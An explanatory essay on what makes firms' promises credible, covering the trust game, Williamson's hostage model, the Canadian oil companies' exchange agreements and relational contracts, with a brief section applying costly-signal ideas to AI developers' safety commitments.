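# Credible commitments by firms: what makes a company's promises believable, and when they fail

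## Why a company's promise is hard to believe

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Economists use the idea to explain how people who do not fully trust each other can trade, and political scientists use it to explain how hostile states sometimes avoid wars that neither wants. It applies to companies because much of what they say publicly or to their partners is about what they will do in the future. For example, a manufacturer tells a supplier that it will keep placing orders, a chemical company tells the town around its plant that it will handle its products with care, and an AI developer tells the public that it will test a model for dangers before releasing it.

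Other people act on such statements. The supplier builds a workshop that would be of little use to any other customer, or the town grants the permit. The company's interest may then change because a rival cuts its prices or the safety programme costs three times the estimate. The managers may have meant what they said, but outsiders can foresee such a change from the start, so they discount the promise. The supplier then never builds the workshop and the town never grants the permit, even though the company has not broken its promise. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, describes the general difficulty that people have to recognise that a deal would benefit them both and also be able to commit to carrying it out.

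A written contract is the obvious remedy, and it usually works for simple dealings. But Oliver Williamson argued in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that all complex contracts are incomplete. An incomplete contract does not cover every situation, because the parties cannot foresee or describe them all. The gaps leave room for opportunism, which means breaking or bending an understanding for gain when the other side cannot prevent it.

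Williamson thought that most people do what they say most of the time, without asking whether it pays. He was interested in the exceptions, which arise when the stakes are high and a large disturbance hits a deal that made no provision for it. If he was right, a company's good conduct in ordinary years is rather weak evidence of how it will act when such a disturbance comes.

In one of his examples, a company buys one of its suppliers and promises to let it keep its profits and run its own business. The company also promises to intervene only when that produces a net gain, which the two will share. Nothing enforces these promises. The new owner controls the accounts, so it can move profit to itself through depreciation charges and internal prices, and it can claim that circumstances called for intervention when they did not.

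Gaps in a contract also make it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone has broken it. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, draws this point from the work of the economist David Kreps. When something unforeseen happens, an employer and an employee may have no shared idea of what fair treatment would have been, so they can't agree on whether the employer provided it. A company's pledge to act "responsibly" has the same weakness.

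### The trust game

Kreps boiled the problem down to a game with two moves in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). An outsider first decides whether to trust a firm. If the outsider does, the firm decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. The two meet only once, and both know the payoffs, which might look like this:

| What happens | Outsider gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider withholds trust | 0 | 0 |
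| Outsider trusts, firm honours | 10 | 10 |
| Outsider trusts, firm abuses | −5 | 15 |

We can solve such a game by working backwards. Suppose the outsider has already trusted the firm. The firm then gets 10 if it honours that trust and 15 if it abuses it, so a firm that cares only about its payoff will abuse it. The outsider can predict this and stays away, since trusting the firm would mean losing 5. Both end up with 0, though each would have preferred the 10 they would get if the firm honoured the outsider's trust. A verbal promise does not help, because the firm would still get 15 by breaking it and only 10 by keeping it.

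The result depends on the outsider being sure of the firm's motives. Suppose instead that some firms would honour trust regardless, and that the outsider believes the chance of facing such a firm is p. Trusting is then worth 10p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is above zero whenever p exceeds one third, so an outsider can rationally deal with a firm that is more likely to cheat than not. If the outsider lost 90 from a breach instead of 5, however, p would have to exceed nine tenths. People who live near a hazardous plant are closer to that position.

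Real people are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, a survey of economists' work on trust, notes that participants in experiments on such games often cooperate more than the theory predicts. It is unclear how far this applies to companies, because a manager who passes up a large profit has to explain it to a board and shareholders, while a participant who passes up a few dollars answers to nobody.

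### The keeping condition

For the firm to honour trust, something has to make abuse worth less to it. Call the extra gain from a breach g, which here is 15 − 10 = 5. Suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability q, and that the firm loses an amount L if they do. Abuse then brings in 15 and costs q × L on average, so a firm that goes by averages compares 15 − q × L with the 10 it gets from honouring. It keeps its word if 10 ≥ 15 − q × L, or, rearranged, if

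g ≤ q × L.

Under the keeping condition, the gain from breaking a promise must not exceed the chance of being caught times the loss that follows. If the gain is 5 and outsiders catch half of all breaches, the firm must stand to lose at least 10. If they catch one in ten, it must stand to lose at least 50. James describes the simpler case in which detection is certain, so the penalty need only exceed the extra gain. He adds that watching the firm must cost the outsider less than the deal is worth, or the outsider will not do it.

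Large penalties cannot always make up for poor detection, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a firm worth 40 in total would gain 5 by breaking a promise, and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine would have to be 50 to deter it, which is more than the firm could pay. Once the chance of detection falls below one in eight, no fine the firm could pay would deter it.

The gain from a breach can also grow after the promise is made. A firm that faces an even chance of detection and a loss of 12 if detected has an expected loss, q × L, of 6. It keeps its word while a breach would bring in 5 but breaks it, even under the same managers, when a change in the market raises that gain to 7. The loss also has to fall on whoever makes the decision if it is to deter a breach. An executive who expects to leave before the breach comes to light faces a much smaller L than the company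 does.

A firm that wants outsiders to believe it can work on these quantities in several ways:

- It can post something of value that it forfeits on a breach, which economists call a hostage.
- It can stake a reputation that earns it money in later dealings.
- It can submit to a court or regulator with the power to punish it.
- It can let outsiders check what it does, which raises q.
- It can hand the decision to someone who does not share in the gain. The firm's own temptation then matters less, and outsiders will want to know whether the firm can replace that person.

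Williamson's lecture lists several supports for a promise, including reputation, disclosure and auditing, private arrangements for settling disputes, and hostages. Without such supports, he argued, people avoid investments that tie them to one partner, bring the work inside a single firm, or never make the deal. He also mentions Mesopotamian tablets from around 1750 BC on which rulers called down curses on themselves if they broke a treaty. One ruler asked that, if he failed his ally, another man should marry his wife and rule his country. Williamson presumed that the parties could find no better way to make their promises credible.

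James points out that outsiders can also pay a firm for good behaviour. Suppose the outsider spends 1 on checking and pays the firm a bonus of 6 for honouring its promise. The firm now gets 16 if it honours the promise and 15 if it abuses the outsider's trust, so it honours it, and the outsider is left with 3. That is better than 0, but it amounts to paying a company not to cheat. The neighbours of a chemical plant would also have trouble raising the money, because they are many and scattered.

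Conscience also affects whether people keep promises. Dupont and Karpoff (2025) model the social and psychological benefits of keeping them. In their model, breaking a promise brings disapproval from others and inner discomfort, which can either replace legal and market penalties or reinforce them. The discomfort is unusual in the keeping condition because it doesn't depend on detection, since the person who broke the promise always knows. Scott Masten and Jens Prüfer (2014) place such inner values at one end of a range of commitment mechanisms and public courts at the other, according to a news item from SIOE, a society for the study of institutions and organisations. Communities and associations that shun members who cheat fall in between.

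James finds it odd that most of these solutions remove the need for trust. To trust someone, in the ordinary sense, is to leave oneself open to harm by them, and an arrangement that gives the firm a sufficient reason to behave removes that exposure. This is mostly good news for anyone dealing with a company, but it means that trust in the ordinary sense is needed only where the keeping condition fails or where nobody can tell whether it holds.

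### How to bind oneself

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later became known for his work on nuclear strategy, gave the classic account of why anyone would want to give up freedom of action. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

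His best-known illustration, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He can prove to the seller that he won't go higher by showing him the bet.

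Schelling saw that the seller could undo this arrangement by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment holds only as long as whoever can cancel it is unwilling to do so. A company that binds itself with a document it is free to amend can cancel the commitment itself.

Unlike the house buyer's commitment, which gets him a better price, a promise binds the promiser for the other side's benefit. Schelling thought a promise was necessary whenever an agreement leaves either party an incentive to cheat. He gives the example of corporations, whose legal privileges, according to textbooks, include the right to sue and the right to be sued. The second seems an odd privilege, but Schelling explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

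According to the essay, pledging one's reputation works only if outsiders can see both the original statement and the outcome. Visible loopholes weaken a threat because the other side can see how the threatener might avoid carrying it out, and the same applies to promises. Some promises are impossible to check. If a government agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", no export figure could prove that it did not. The parties may then have to settle for something measurable that is not quite what they care about, such as a fixed increase in exports.

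Schelling gives the example of the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency had not yet set the basic allotments and would have to use its judgment to set them. Nobody could have checked later whether a country's share included a reward or a penalty, so the announcement was not very convincing. A company's promise to spend "more" on safety is hard to check for the same reason if the company doesn't publish what it spends now.

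He also suggested splitting a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one instalment. But if both reason strictly backward from the end, whoever gives last is tempted to withhold the final instalment, the other expects this and is tempted to withhold the one before, and so on back to the first. The method therefore relies on each person valuing the rest of the exchange and expecting the other to value it too.

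### Acts that bind and acts that reveal

Some acts make a promise more believable by changing the firm's later incentives. Others only give outsiders information about what kind of firm it is. The political scientist James Fearon drew a related distinction for states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), between tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, for example by making a public threat that their own voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they pay up front, as in mobilising troops. According to *International Institutions* (Martin 2010), scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

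For a company, tying hands raises L, the loss from breaking a promise, but sinking costs does not. A firm that has built an expensive safety laboratory has spent the money whether or not it later heeds the laboratory's findings, and it gains as much as before from ignoring them. The spending can still be evidence of the firm's intentions, but only if a firm with worse intentions would not have done the same.

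The trust game shows how demanding that requirement is. Being trusted is worth 10 to a firm that will honour that trust and 15 to one that will abuse it. If both had to burn the same sum to win the outsider's trust, the dishonest firm could afford to burn more, so burning money doesn't prove honesty in this game. The act has to cost the honest firm less. If it cost the honest firm 4 and the dishonest one 16, only the honest firm would gain by it. A costly signal here means an act that a party with bad intentions would find too expensive to copy. Opening the books to a reputable auditor can qualify, since it costs little to a firm with nothing to hide. Schelling similarly observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false.

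A signal of this kind also becomes less reliable over time. It shows what the firm was like when it acted, and a new chief executive or owner may have different goals.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extends Fearon's pair to four by asking when the cost falls and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Installment costs are future costs that the sender bears either way, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to artificial intelligence in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023), and CSET gives examples of each:

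| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover it? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

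Real cases usually combine these types. Quek gives the example of troop mobilisation, which costs money immediately and also makes backing down embarrassing. In his experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones for three of the mechanisms, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, where even a low cost raised credibility. The work is about international relations, so it is at best suggestive for companies, but it gives some reason to doubt that a low-cost pledge makes a company much more believable.

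CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, since a developer that ignores a test result does not pay for its testing facility a second time. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if someone would notice a missed test and make the developer suffer for it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs differently from governments, and that openness, which makes signals easier to read, can conflict with privacy and security. This limits q for an AI developer, because it may have good reason to keep secret the details that outsiders would need to check a safety claim.

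One of the report's case studies covers companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It discusses how OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document on the model's risks and testing, and how Anthropic delayed launching Claude, its own chatbot. Holding back a finished product means giving up customers and attention, so the delay was some evidence of what Anthropic cared about at the time, but it didn't add any penalty for rushing the next model.

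## Investments as hostages: the oil companies' exchange agreements

An investment that a firm has already made can hold it to a promise if breaking the promise would mean losing the investment's value. Suppose an oil company builds a refinery larger than it needs because another company has agreed to take part of the output. If the oil company later cheats that customer and the customer leaves, part of the refinery stands idle. Anthropic's delay in launching Claude did not bind it to its promises in this way.

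The extra refining capacity is a specific investment, meaning one that is worth much more inside a particular relationship or use than outside it. Such investments are central to transaction-cost economics, which studies what it costs people to arrange, supervise and adapt their dealings with each other. The field goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and answered that using the market has its own costs. Williamson recalled in his Nobel lecture that for decades this idea explained too much, because anyone could cite some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. He identified which dealings would be costly. Ordinary market contracts usually work well for assets that have many uses, but much worse once buyer and supplier depend on each other.

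A car-parts supplier might spend $100,000 on dies, the shaped tools that stamp metal, which fit only one carmaker's design. Each part then costs $5 to make, and the carmaker has agreed to buy 50,000 of them at $7, which would just repay the dies. Once the dies exist, the carmaker offers only $5.50. The supplier accepts because this is still more than the $5 cost of making each part, but it recovers only $25,000 of its $100,000. Using the other side's specific investment, once made, to force better terms is called hold-up. A supplier that expects it will not buy the dies.

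A carmaker can solve the problem with dies by buying them itself, lending them to the lowest-bidding supplier, and taking them back if the two fall out. This doesn't work for a refinery or a trained workforce. The two companies could merge, but merging has drawbacks of its own. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) proposed another solution: the buyer can reassure the supplier by putting something of its own at risk. He called this a "hostage", after the relatives rulers once exchanged to secure treaties, and he thought modern companies routinely did the same thing without using the name.

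### A buyer's hostage, step by step

Williamson set out the argument as a small model, which he reworked in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A buyer orders one unit of a good before knowing how much it will value the good. The supplier then installs its equipment. Later the buyer learns its value for the good, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and either takes delivery or cancels. Both sides are risk-neutral, and competition among suppliers holds the price to the level at which they expect to break even.

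Williamson used symbols, but the numbers here are examples that satisfy his conditions. With general equipment, a unit costs 0.45 to make, and the supplier avoids the whole cost if the buyer cancels. With specialised equipment, the supplier spends 0.15 in advance, which it cannot recover if the buyer cancels, and another 0.20 if it makes the unit.

If a single company owned both sides of the deal and used general equipment, it would produce whenever the good was worth more than 0.45. That happens 55 per cent of the time, with an average gain of 0.275, so the expected surplus is 0.55 × 0.275, or about 0.151. With specialised equipment it would produce whenever the good was worth more than 0.20, which happens 80 per cent of the time, with an average gain of 0.40. The expected gain is 0.32, or 0.17 after subtracting the 0.15 spent in advance. Specialised equipment is therefore slightly better.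 The margin is thin, even though its total cost is 0.35 a unit compared with 0.45, because the company spends the 0.15 even when it produces nothing. If the advance cost rose above about 0.169, general equipment would be better.

Now separate the two companies and let the buyer cancel freely. The supplier receives the price p only if the buyer takes delivery, which happens with probability 1 − p. To break even on specialised equipment it needs

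(1 − p) × (p − 0.20) = 0.15.

The lowest price that solves this is 0.50. A price of 0.70 also solves it, but a competitor would undercut it. At 0.50, the buyer takes delivery half the time and gains 0.25 on average when it does, so its expected surplus is 0.125. It would expect 0.151 if it ordered at 0.45 from a supplier with general equipment, so the better technology goes unused. The waste occurs when the good is worth between 0.20 and 0.50, because the buyer then turns down something worth more than it would cost to make.

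Suppose instead that the buyer pledges 0.15, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier can now charge 0.35, because it recovers its advance spending through a margin of 0.15 if it delivers and through the forfeited pledge if it does not. Taking delivery costs the buyer 0.35 and cancelling costs it 0.15, so it takes the good whenever the good is worth more than the difference of 0.20, as the single company would. Its average gain on delivery is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which it gets 80 per cent of the time, and it loses 0.15 in the other 20 per cent. The surplus is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

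In the keeping condition, q is 1 because the supplier is certain to notice a cancellation, and the buyer honours its order if cancelling would save it no more than 0.15. Even with the hostage, the buyer is free to cancel when the good is worth almost nothing, which is desirable because making the good would then be a waste.

The supplier only breaks even in each of these arrangements, so the whole improvement goes to the buyer. Williamson emphasized this. The buyer got a lower price in return for the pledge, and it can't reasonably expect that price without the risk of losing the pledge. Someone who looks only at the moment when the supplier seizes the buyer's money may miss this and suspect an abuse of power.

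Williamson applied the same reasoning to franchising. A restaurant owner on a busy road can save money by serving bad food to travellers who will never come back, but this hurts the whole chain. Williamson quotes the economist Benjamin Klein, who suggested that franchisors guard against this by renting the site to the owner on a short lease. If the franchisor ends the contract, the owner has to move out and loses whatever they spent on the premises and cannot recover by selling. Williamson argued that independent owners who shared a brand would want much the same rule for each other. He was answering courts and critics, who often treated such terms as something a powerful company imposes on a weak one.

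### What the holder does with the hostage

In the model, the supplier keeps the pledge only if the buyer cancels. But a supplier would gain by keeping a valuable pledge whatever the buyer does. Williamson described several ways it might do so. It could withhold information or cooperate so grudgingly that the buyer gives up and cancels. It could claim to have spent 0.15 on special equipment, spend much less, and then find a technicality that lets it keep the money. Or it could use the equipment to enter the buyer's own market after taking the hostage. A buyer that foresees any of this will pledge less or demand better terms in return.

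One remedy is to offer something that the giver values highly but the holder has little use for. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. He would do better to send the ugly one, because the holder would have less reason to invent a pretext for keeping her.

However, a hostage that is worthless to the supplier does not compensate it when the buyer cancels. In the numerical example, suppose the buyer still loses 0.15 by cancelling but the supplier gets nothing. The supplier must then recover its advance spending from completed sales alone, which raises the break-even price from 0.35 to 0.40.

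| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes delivery if the good is worth more than | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General equipment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.151 |
| Specialised, no hostage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Specialised, hostage of 0.15 that the supplier keeps | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.170 |
| Specialised, hostage of 0.15 that is useless to the supplier | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.131 |

With the useless hostage, specialised equipment is a little more attractive than with no hostage, but general equipment is still better. A larger hostage would not help. Even if the buyer never cancelled for fear of losing it, the surplus would reach only 0.150, because the supplier would be making goods that nobody wanted. So the advice to send the ugly princess holds mainly where forfeiture will be rare. Williamson's example is a supplier that does not fear cancelled orders and only wants to tell reliable customers from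 unreliable ones. Where honest cancellations are common, the supplier needs the money from the hostage, and both sides must accept some risk that the supplier will take it unfairly.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) distinguishes three uses of a hostage: binding the giver, compensating the holder, and signalling what the giver is like. He added a hostage to the trust game that Kreps used. In the version where the firm gets 10 for honouring trust and 15 for abusing it, the hostage binds the firm if losing it would reduce the firm's payoff by more than 5.

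A hostage can also be too large, because an honest firm may lose it through bad luck. If that risk were one in ten, a hostage worth 100 would cost the firm 10 on average, which is everything it stood to gain by being trusted. This may be why companies rarely stake their whole existence on a promise, even one they intend to keep. Raub also found that a hostage, like any costly signal, reveals a reliable partner only if posting it costs that partner less than it would cost an unreliable one.

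His main example is an employee whose employer is about to pay for expensive training. The employee can agree to repay the cost if he leaves early, which both binds him and compensates the employer. Or he can buy a house near the office. The house is worth nothing to the employer, who has no reason to seize it. The employer also does not have to do anything to carry out the penalty, because the employee bears the cost of moving again if he leaves for a distant job. If the holder had to destroy a hostage that was useless to it, it would gain nothing by doing so and might prefer to forgive the breach and keep trading. A hostage that the giver loses automatically avoids this problem.

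Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, tested a model of this kind on a set of scenarios. Raub later summarized their findings and those of other experiments on the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Hostages had a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they would compensate the holder. In the simplest version of the theory, a hostage only has to bind the giver. People apparently also care about what they will receive if the promise is broken, which makes a hostage less effective if it is useless to them.

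### Two refiners, two regions

Williamson thought companies could avoid the problem of the holder by each putting an investment at risk. Each would keep its own plant, but the plant would be worth less if the deal collapsed. His main case was the oil industry, where rival companies regularly supplied each other with petrol.

In a simple exchange agreement, refiner A has a plant in Montreal, refiner B has one in the Maritime provinces on the Atlantic coast, and both have petrol stations in both regions. A supplies B's stations in Montreal, and B supplies a similar volume to A's stations in the Maritimes. One pays the other only to settle the difference. According to Morrow, in *The Petroleum Inquiry Report*, 16 per cent of the products that Imperial Oil delivered in Canada in 1981 came from other refiners, and Imperial supplied them with comparable volumes. For some companies the share was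 much higher. Under a set of agreements between Gulf and Texaco, Gulf refined oil for Texaco in Edmonton and Montreal, and Texaco refined oil for Gulf at Nanticoke, Ontario.

Williamson did not think that saving the cost of shipping petrol across the country, the usual defence of these agreements, explained why each supplier insisted on buying from its own customer. Ordinary sales would have saved the same transport, and companies could have bought and sold through a central market without caring who was on the other side.

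In his explanation, a refiner that agrees to supply a rival for years builds more capacity than its own stations need. If the rival walks away, the refiner has to sell the extra output at distress prices. A customer that supplied nothing in return could force better terms by threatening to leave, but one that had built spare capacity in another region for the same exchange would suffer the same damage if it left.

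Williamson also showed that the exchange leads each side to take delivery at the right times. In a slightly adapted version of his example, two refiners sell to each other at a price of 2 per unit, and each unit costs 1 to make. Both know that if one refuses delivery, the other will too.

| Value of the unit to the company buying it | Gain from the purchase | Gain from its own sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
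| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

A company that only buys would refuse the unit worth 1.9, though it costs 1 to make. A company that also sells would accept it, because refusing would save 0.1 but lose a sale worth 1. Its partner would notice the refusal at once, since nobody would collect the petrol. When the unit is worth nothing, both companies stop, which is again efficient.

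This depends on the two companies being in similar positions. Demand has to rise and fall together in both regions, and both companies need to have sunk money in advance. If one had general equipment and a unit cost of 1.95, it would earn only 0.05 on its own sale and would refuse the unit worth 1.9 while its partner still wanted to trade. Williamson recognised that an agreement could drift out of balance in other ways, for instance if one refinery was running near full capacity and the other was half empty. The company with the half-empty refinery would then have much more to lose if the agreement broke down.

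### Hostages or collusion?

The United States Federal Trade Commission, however, argued in a 1973 case against the largest oil companies that exchanges helped to make them dependent on one another and so dampened competition. Robert Bertrand, Canada's Director of Investigation and Research, the official who investigated competition cases, made the same allegation in his seven-volume statement, *The state of competition in the Canadian petroleum industry* (1981). His inquiry had begun in 1973, after people acting for the Consumers' Association of Canada complained about a rise in petrol and heating-oil prices.

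Bertrand's volume on refining drew on internal company papers that economists rarely see, and Williamson took most of his evidence from it. In one document, Gulf described the industry as grudgingly willing to accept a newcomer "who has paid his ante", meaning one who had invested in refining, distribution and selling. Companies without such investments got supplies on worse terms or not at all. Bertrand read this as a barrier that large companies had set up against small ones.

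Williamson saw the ante as a hostage. A company that has invested nothing loses little by walking away from an agreement, so a supplier would be right to charge it more. He could cite a paper in which Shell answered Imperial's complaint that it had not invested enough in the Maritimes. Shell said that its spending in Montreal counted, through the exchange, as spending in the Maritimes, "so we have paid an entrance fee". This reasoning is very close to Williamson's theory, though Shell had presumably never heard of it.

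Other documents fit his account less well. Imperial and Shell signed their exchange agreement in 1963. By 1972 Imperial was unhappy that Shell was growing so fast in the Maritimes on petrol from Imperial's facilities. It renewed the agreement only after adding a price penalty if Shell grew faster than "normal growth rates", and it generally barred Shell from buying supplies for the region from other suppliers. Gulf also held that it should supply competitors only with what they needed for normal growth.

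Williamson suggested that such limits could keep the hostages in balance. If Shell won enough customers with Imperial's petrol, it could build its own refinery and abandon the exchange, and if it had other suppliers, it could play them off against Imperial. He also accepted that the limits might divide the market. The hostage theory explains well why refiners swapped petrol and wanted partners with refineries. It is a weaker defence of a penalty on selling more, because drivers in the Maritimes would have gained from the growth Imperial was discouraging.

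The structure of the industry does not settle the matter either, because Canada in the 1980s fitted Williamson's descriptions of both honest and harmful exchanges. He expected an honest exchange to be long-term, to involve a significant share of each plant's capacity, and to occur where efficient plants are large compared with the volumes traded. He expected a harmful one where a few companies dominate and newcomers find it hard to enter. Morrow reports that an efficient refinery produced about 200,000 barrels a day and the whole country used about 1.5 million, so seven or eight such plants could have supplied it. Because efficient plants were so large relative to demand, four companies accounted for about 70 per cent of refinery production.

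One newcomer's experience can also support either side. Pacific Petroleums began making petrol at Taylor, in northeastern British Columbia, in 1958. It had hoped to sell to the companies that already supplied the area, but they would take only as much of its petrol as it took of theirs elsewhere. So it had to develop petrol stations around Edmonton, Kamloops and Vancouver. In Williamson's terms, its investment in those stations was a hostage. But the cities may not have needed more stations, and the expense might have kept a poorer company from entering the market.

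Bertrand wanted a ban on reciprocal supply agreements lasting more than 90 days unless a tribunal, the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission, approved them. His statement alleged that Canadians had overpaid the oil industry by some 12 billion dollars. In *Competition in the Canadian Petroleum Industry* (1986), the Commission compared the statement to a prosecutor's opening statement, which gives only one side's case. After hearing the companies and other witnesses over several years, the Commission largely rejected the claim of overcharging. It found no evidence that refiners had ever exchanged petrol on the condition that its resale be restricted.

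Morrow notes that the Commission also declined to recommend the ban, partly because refiners had shown that exchanges could make supplies more secure. The Commission preferred to have a tribunal judge agreements case by case. But it worried that exchanges might leave less petrol for independent dealers to buy on the open market, and it objected to some side terms, such as those giving a supplier the right to all of a customer's business.

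On this evidence, the agreements probably helped rivals rely on each other, and some of their terms probably also restrained competition. Williamson allowed for this in a footnote, warning that suppliers could use the same devices to ally against their customers, so a commitment that is entirely credible to the companies making it can still harm people outside the deal.

### When specific investment invites hold-up

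The supplier with the special dies was exposed because the carmaker could threaten to buy elsewhere. Nicita and Vatiero, in *The 'Fundamental Transformation' Reconsidered*, point out that this threat requires another supplier to buy from. They compare Williamson's theory with the work of Avinash Dixit, an economist who showed in 1980 that a company can keep rivals out of its market by building a large plant that it cannot sell or convert. A potential rival sees that the company will keep producing heavily whatever happens, expects to lose money, and stays away.

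Nicita and Vatiero's model has one buyer, an established seller and a possible newcomer that would have to pay a fixed cost to enter. If the newcomer enters, the buyer can play the two sellers off against each other, and the established seller, foreseeing this, invests too little. But the established seller may be able to invest so much that the newcomer stays out. The buyer then has no other seller to turn to and cannot credibly threaten to leave. Nicita and Vatiero conclude that investors need protection from hold-up only where the market stays competitive. Elsewhere, extra protection is wasteful, and the seller may already be investing too much.

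Williamson's 1983 article distinguished credible commitments, which support exchange, from credible threats, which companies use against rivals, but observed that both usually rest on irreversible investments. In Nicita and Vatiero's account, a seller's single plant serves as both a commitment and a threat. The danger of hold-up remains, but the buyer now faces it because it has only one possible supplier.

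Ellman (2005), in *Specificity Revisited*, raised a different objection. In Williamson's model, the supplier's investment lowers its own costs. If the buyer could sign a binding long-term contract at a fixed price, the supplier would keep all the savings and need no hostage. Yet franchisors and employers often can sign long contracts, and they still choose arrangements that would leave one side badly off if the two separated. Ellman argues that they do this because some investments mainly benefit the other party.

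Ellman gives the example of an employer and an employee. Working hard in the first year costs the employee 8. It brings the employer an immediate benefit of 5 and raises the value of the employee's second-year work from 10 to 16. The total gain of 11 exceeds the cost, so the effort is worthwhile. The contract lets the employer keep him for a second year at a wage of 16, which it will do only if he has worked hard. If it lets him go, he can earn 9 elsewhere. Hard work therefore gains him 16 − 9 = 7, less than the 8 it costs, so he doesn't do it. If the contract also bars him from working for competitors, his outside earnings fall to 0. Hard work then gains him 16, and he does it. The clause works by making separation wasteful, much as an army commits itself to fight by burning the bridges behind it. Ellman also warns that if only one side controls such an arrangement, that side may use it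 to extract money instead of improving incentives.

Murrell and Păun's *Caveat Venditor* provides evidence from Romania on how companies behave when only one side is exposed. It uses a 2001 survey of 254 firms with at least 50 employees in industry, construction and wholesale trade. The survey asked about particular deals, including what each side had invested in them and how detailed the contract was. Contracts were more detailed when sellers had invested more in the relationship, and less detailed when buyers had invested more.

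Murrell and Păun explain this with a version of Williamson's hostages. Suppose a deal will bring in 100, and the seller has to sink 40 into it and the buyer 10. They agree to split the remaining 50 equally. Without an enforceable contract, the buyer can reopen the bargain once both have spent their money, and if they are equally strong bargainers, they will split the whole 100. The seller ends up with 50 − 40 = 10 and the buyer with 50 − 10 = 40. A detailed contract that costs 10 to write leaves 40 to share, or 20 each, so the seller insists on one. But if the buyer had to sink 35 instead of 10, the seller would get only 7.5 with the contract and 10 without it, so the buyer's larger investment would make the contract unnecessary.

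Romanian sellers were usually the exposed side because credit was scarce and customers seldom paid in advance. Over half of the buyers prepaid nothing, and only 6 per cent paid more than half the bill before delivery. From a list of 16 methods for preventing or settling problems, sales managers reported using 2.3 per deal and purchasing managers 1.5.

The opposite effects of buyers' and sellers' investments appear only with methods that allow for unmeasured features of a deal that may affect both the investment and the contract, not in a standard regression. Murrell and Păun had a reason to expect this. A seller short of cash that has paid heavily to set up production has less left for the kinds of investment that the survey recorded, so the most exposed sellers can look less exposed than they are. This explanation is plausible, and their model predicted the direction of the error, but the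 finding depends on it.

Murrell and Păun doubted that sellers in that position could rely much on a customer's wish to keep its good name and go on trading in Romania at the time. The economy was undergoing deep reforms, and inflation was 45.7 per cent in 2000 and 34.5 per cent in 2001, so the prospect of future business gave customers less reason to behave well.

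## Reputation and corporate culture: Kreps's theory and Lincoln Electric

A company that expects to trade for decades has a good reason to protect its name, unlike the Romanian customers in Murrell and Păun's survey. The company can use its reputation as a hostage without handing anything over.

### The trust game without a last round

In the one-shot trust game, the firm abuses an outsider's trust because doing so earns it 15, while honouring that trust earns it 10. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round with no fixed end, and the outsider trusts the firm until the first abuse and never again.

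The firm's choice now depends on δ (delta), the weight it puts on a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now, either because the firm is impatient or because the dealings may stop before then. A firm that always honours trust gets 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A firm that abuses it gets 15 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring therefore pays if

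15 ≤ 10/(1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one third. In the keeping condition, the gain g is still 5 and outsiders are certain to notice a breach. The loss L is the value of all the later rounds, 10δ/(1 − δ). That is exactly 5 when δ is one third, and 90 when δ is 0.9.

Economists call an informal understanding of this kind a relational contract. No court enforces it, and the parties keep to it because they value their future dealings with each other. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) collects evidence that people respond to the value of future dealings roughly as the theory predicts. In one experiment, players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. In Vietnam in the mid-1990s, suppliers gave customers more time to pay when few similar suppliers were nearby, presumably because a customer who cheated would have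 had trouble finding another supplier.

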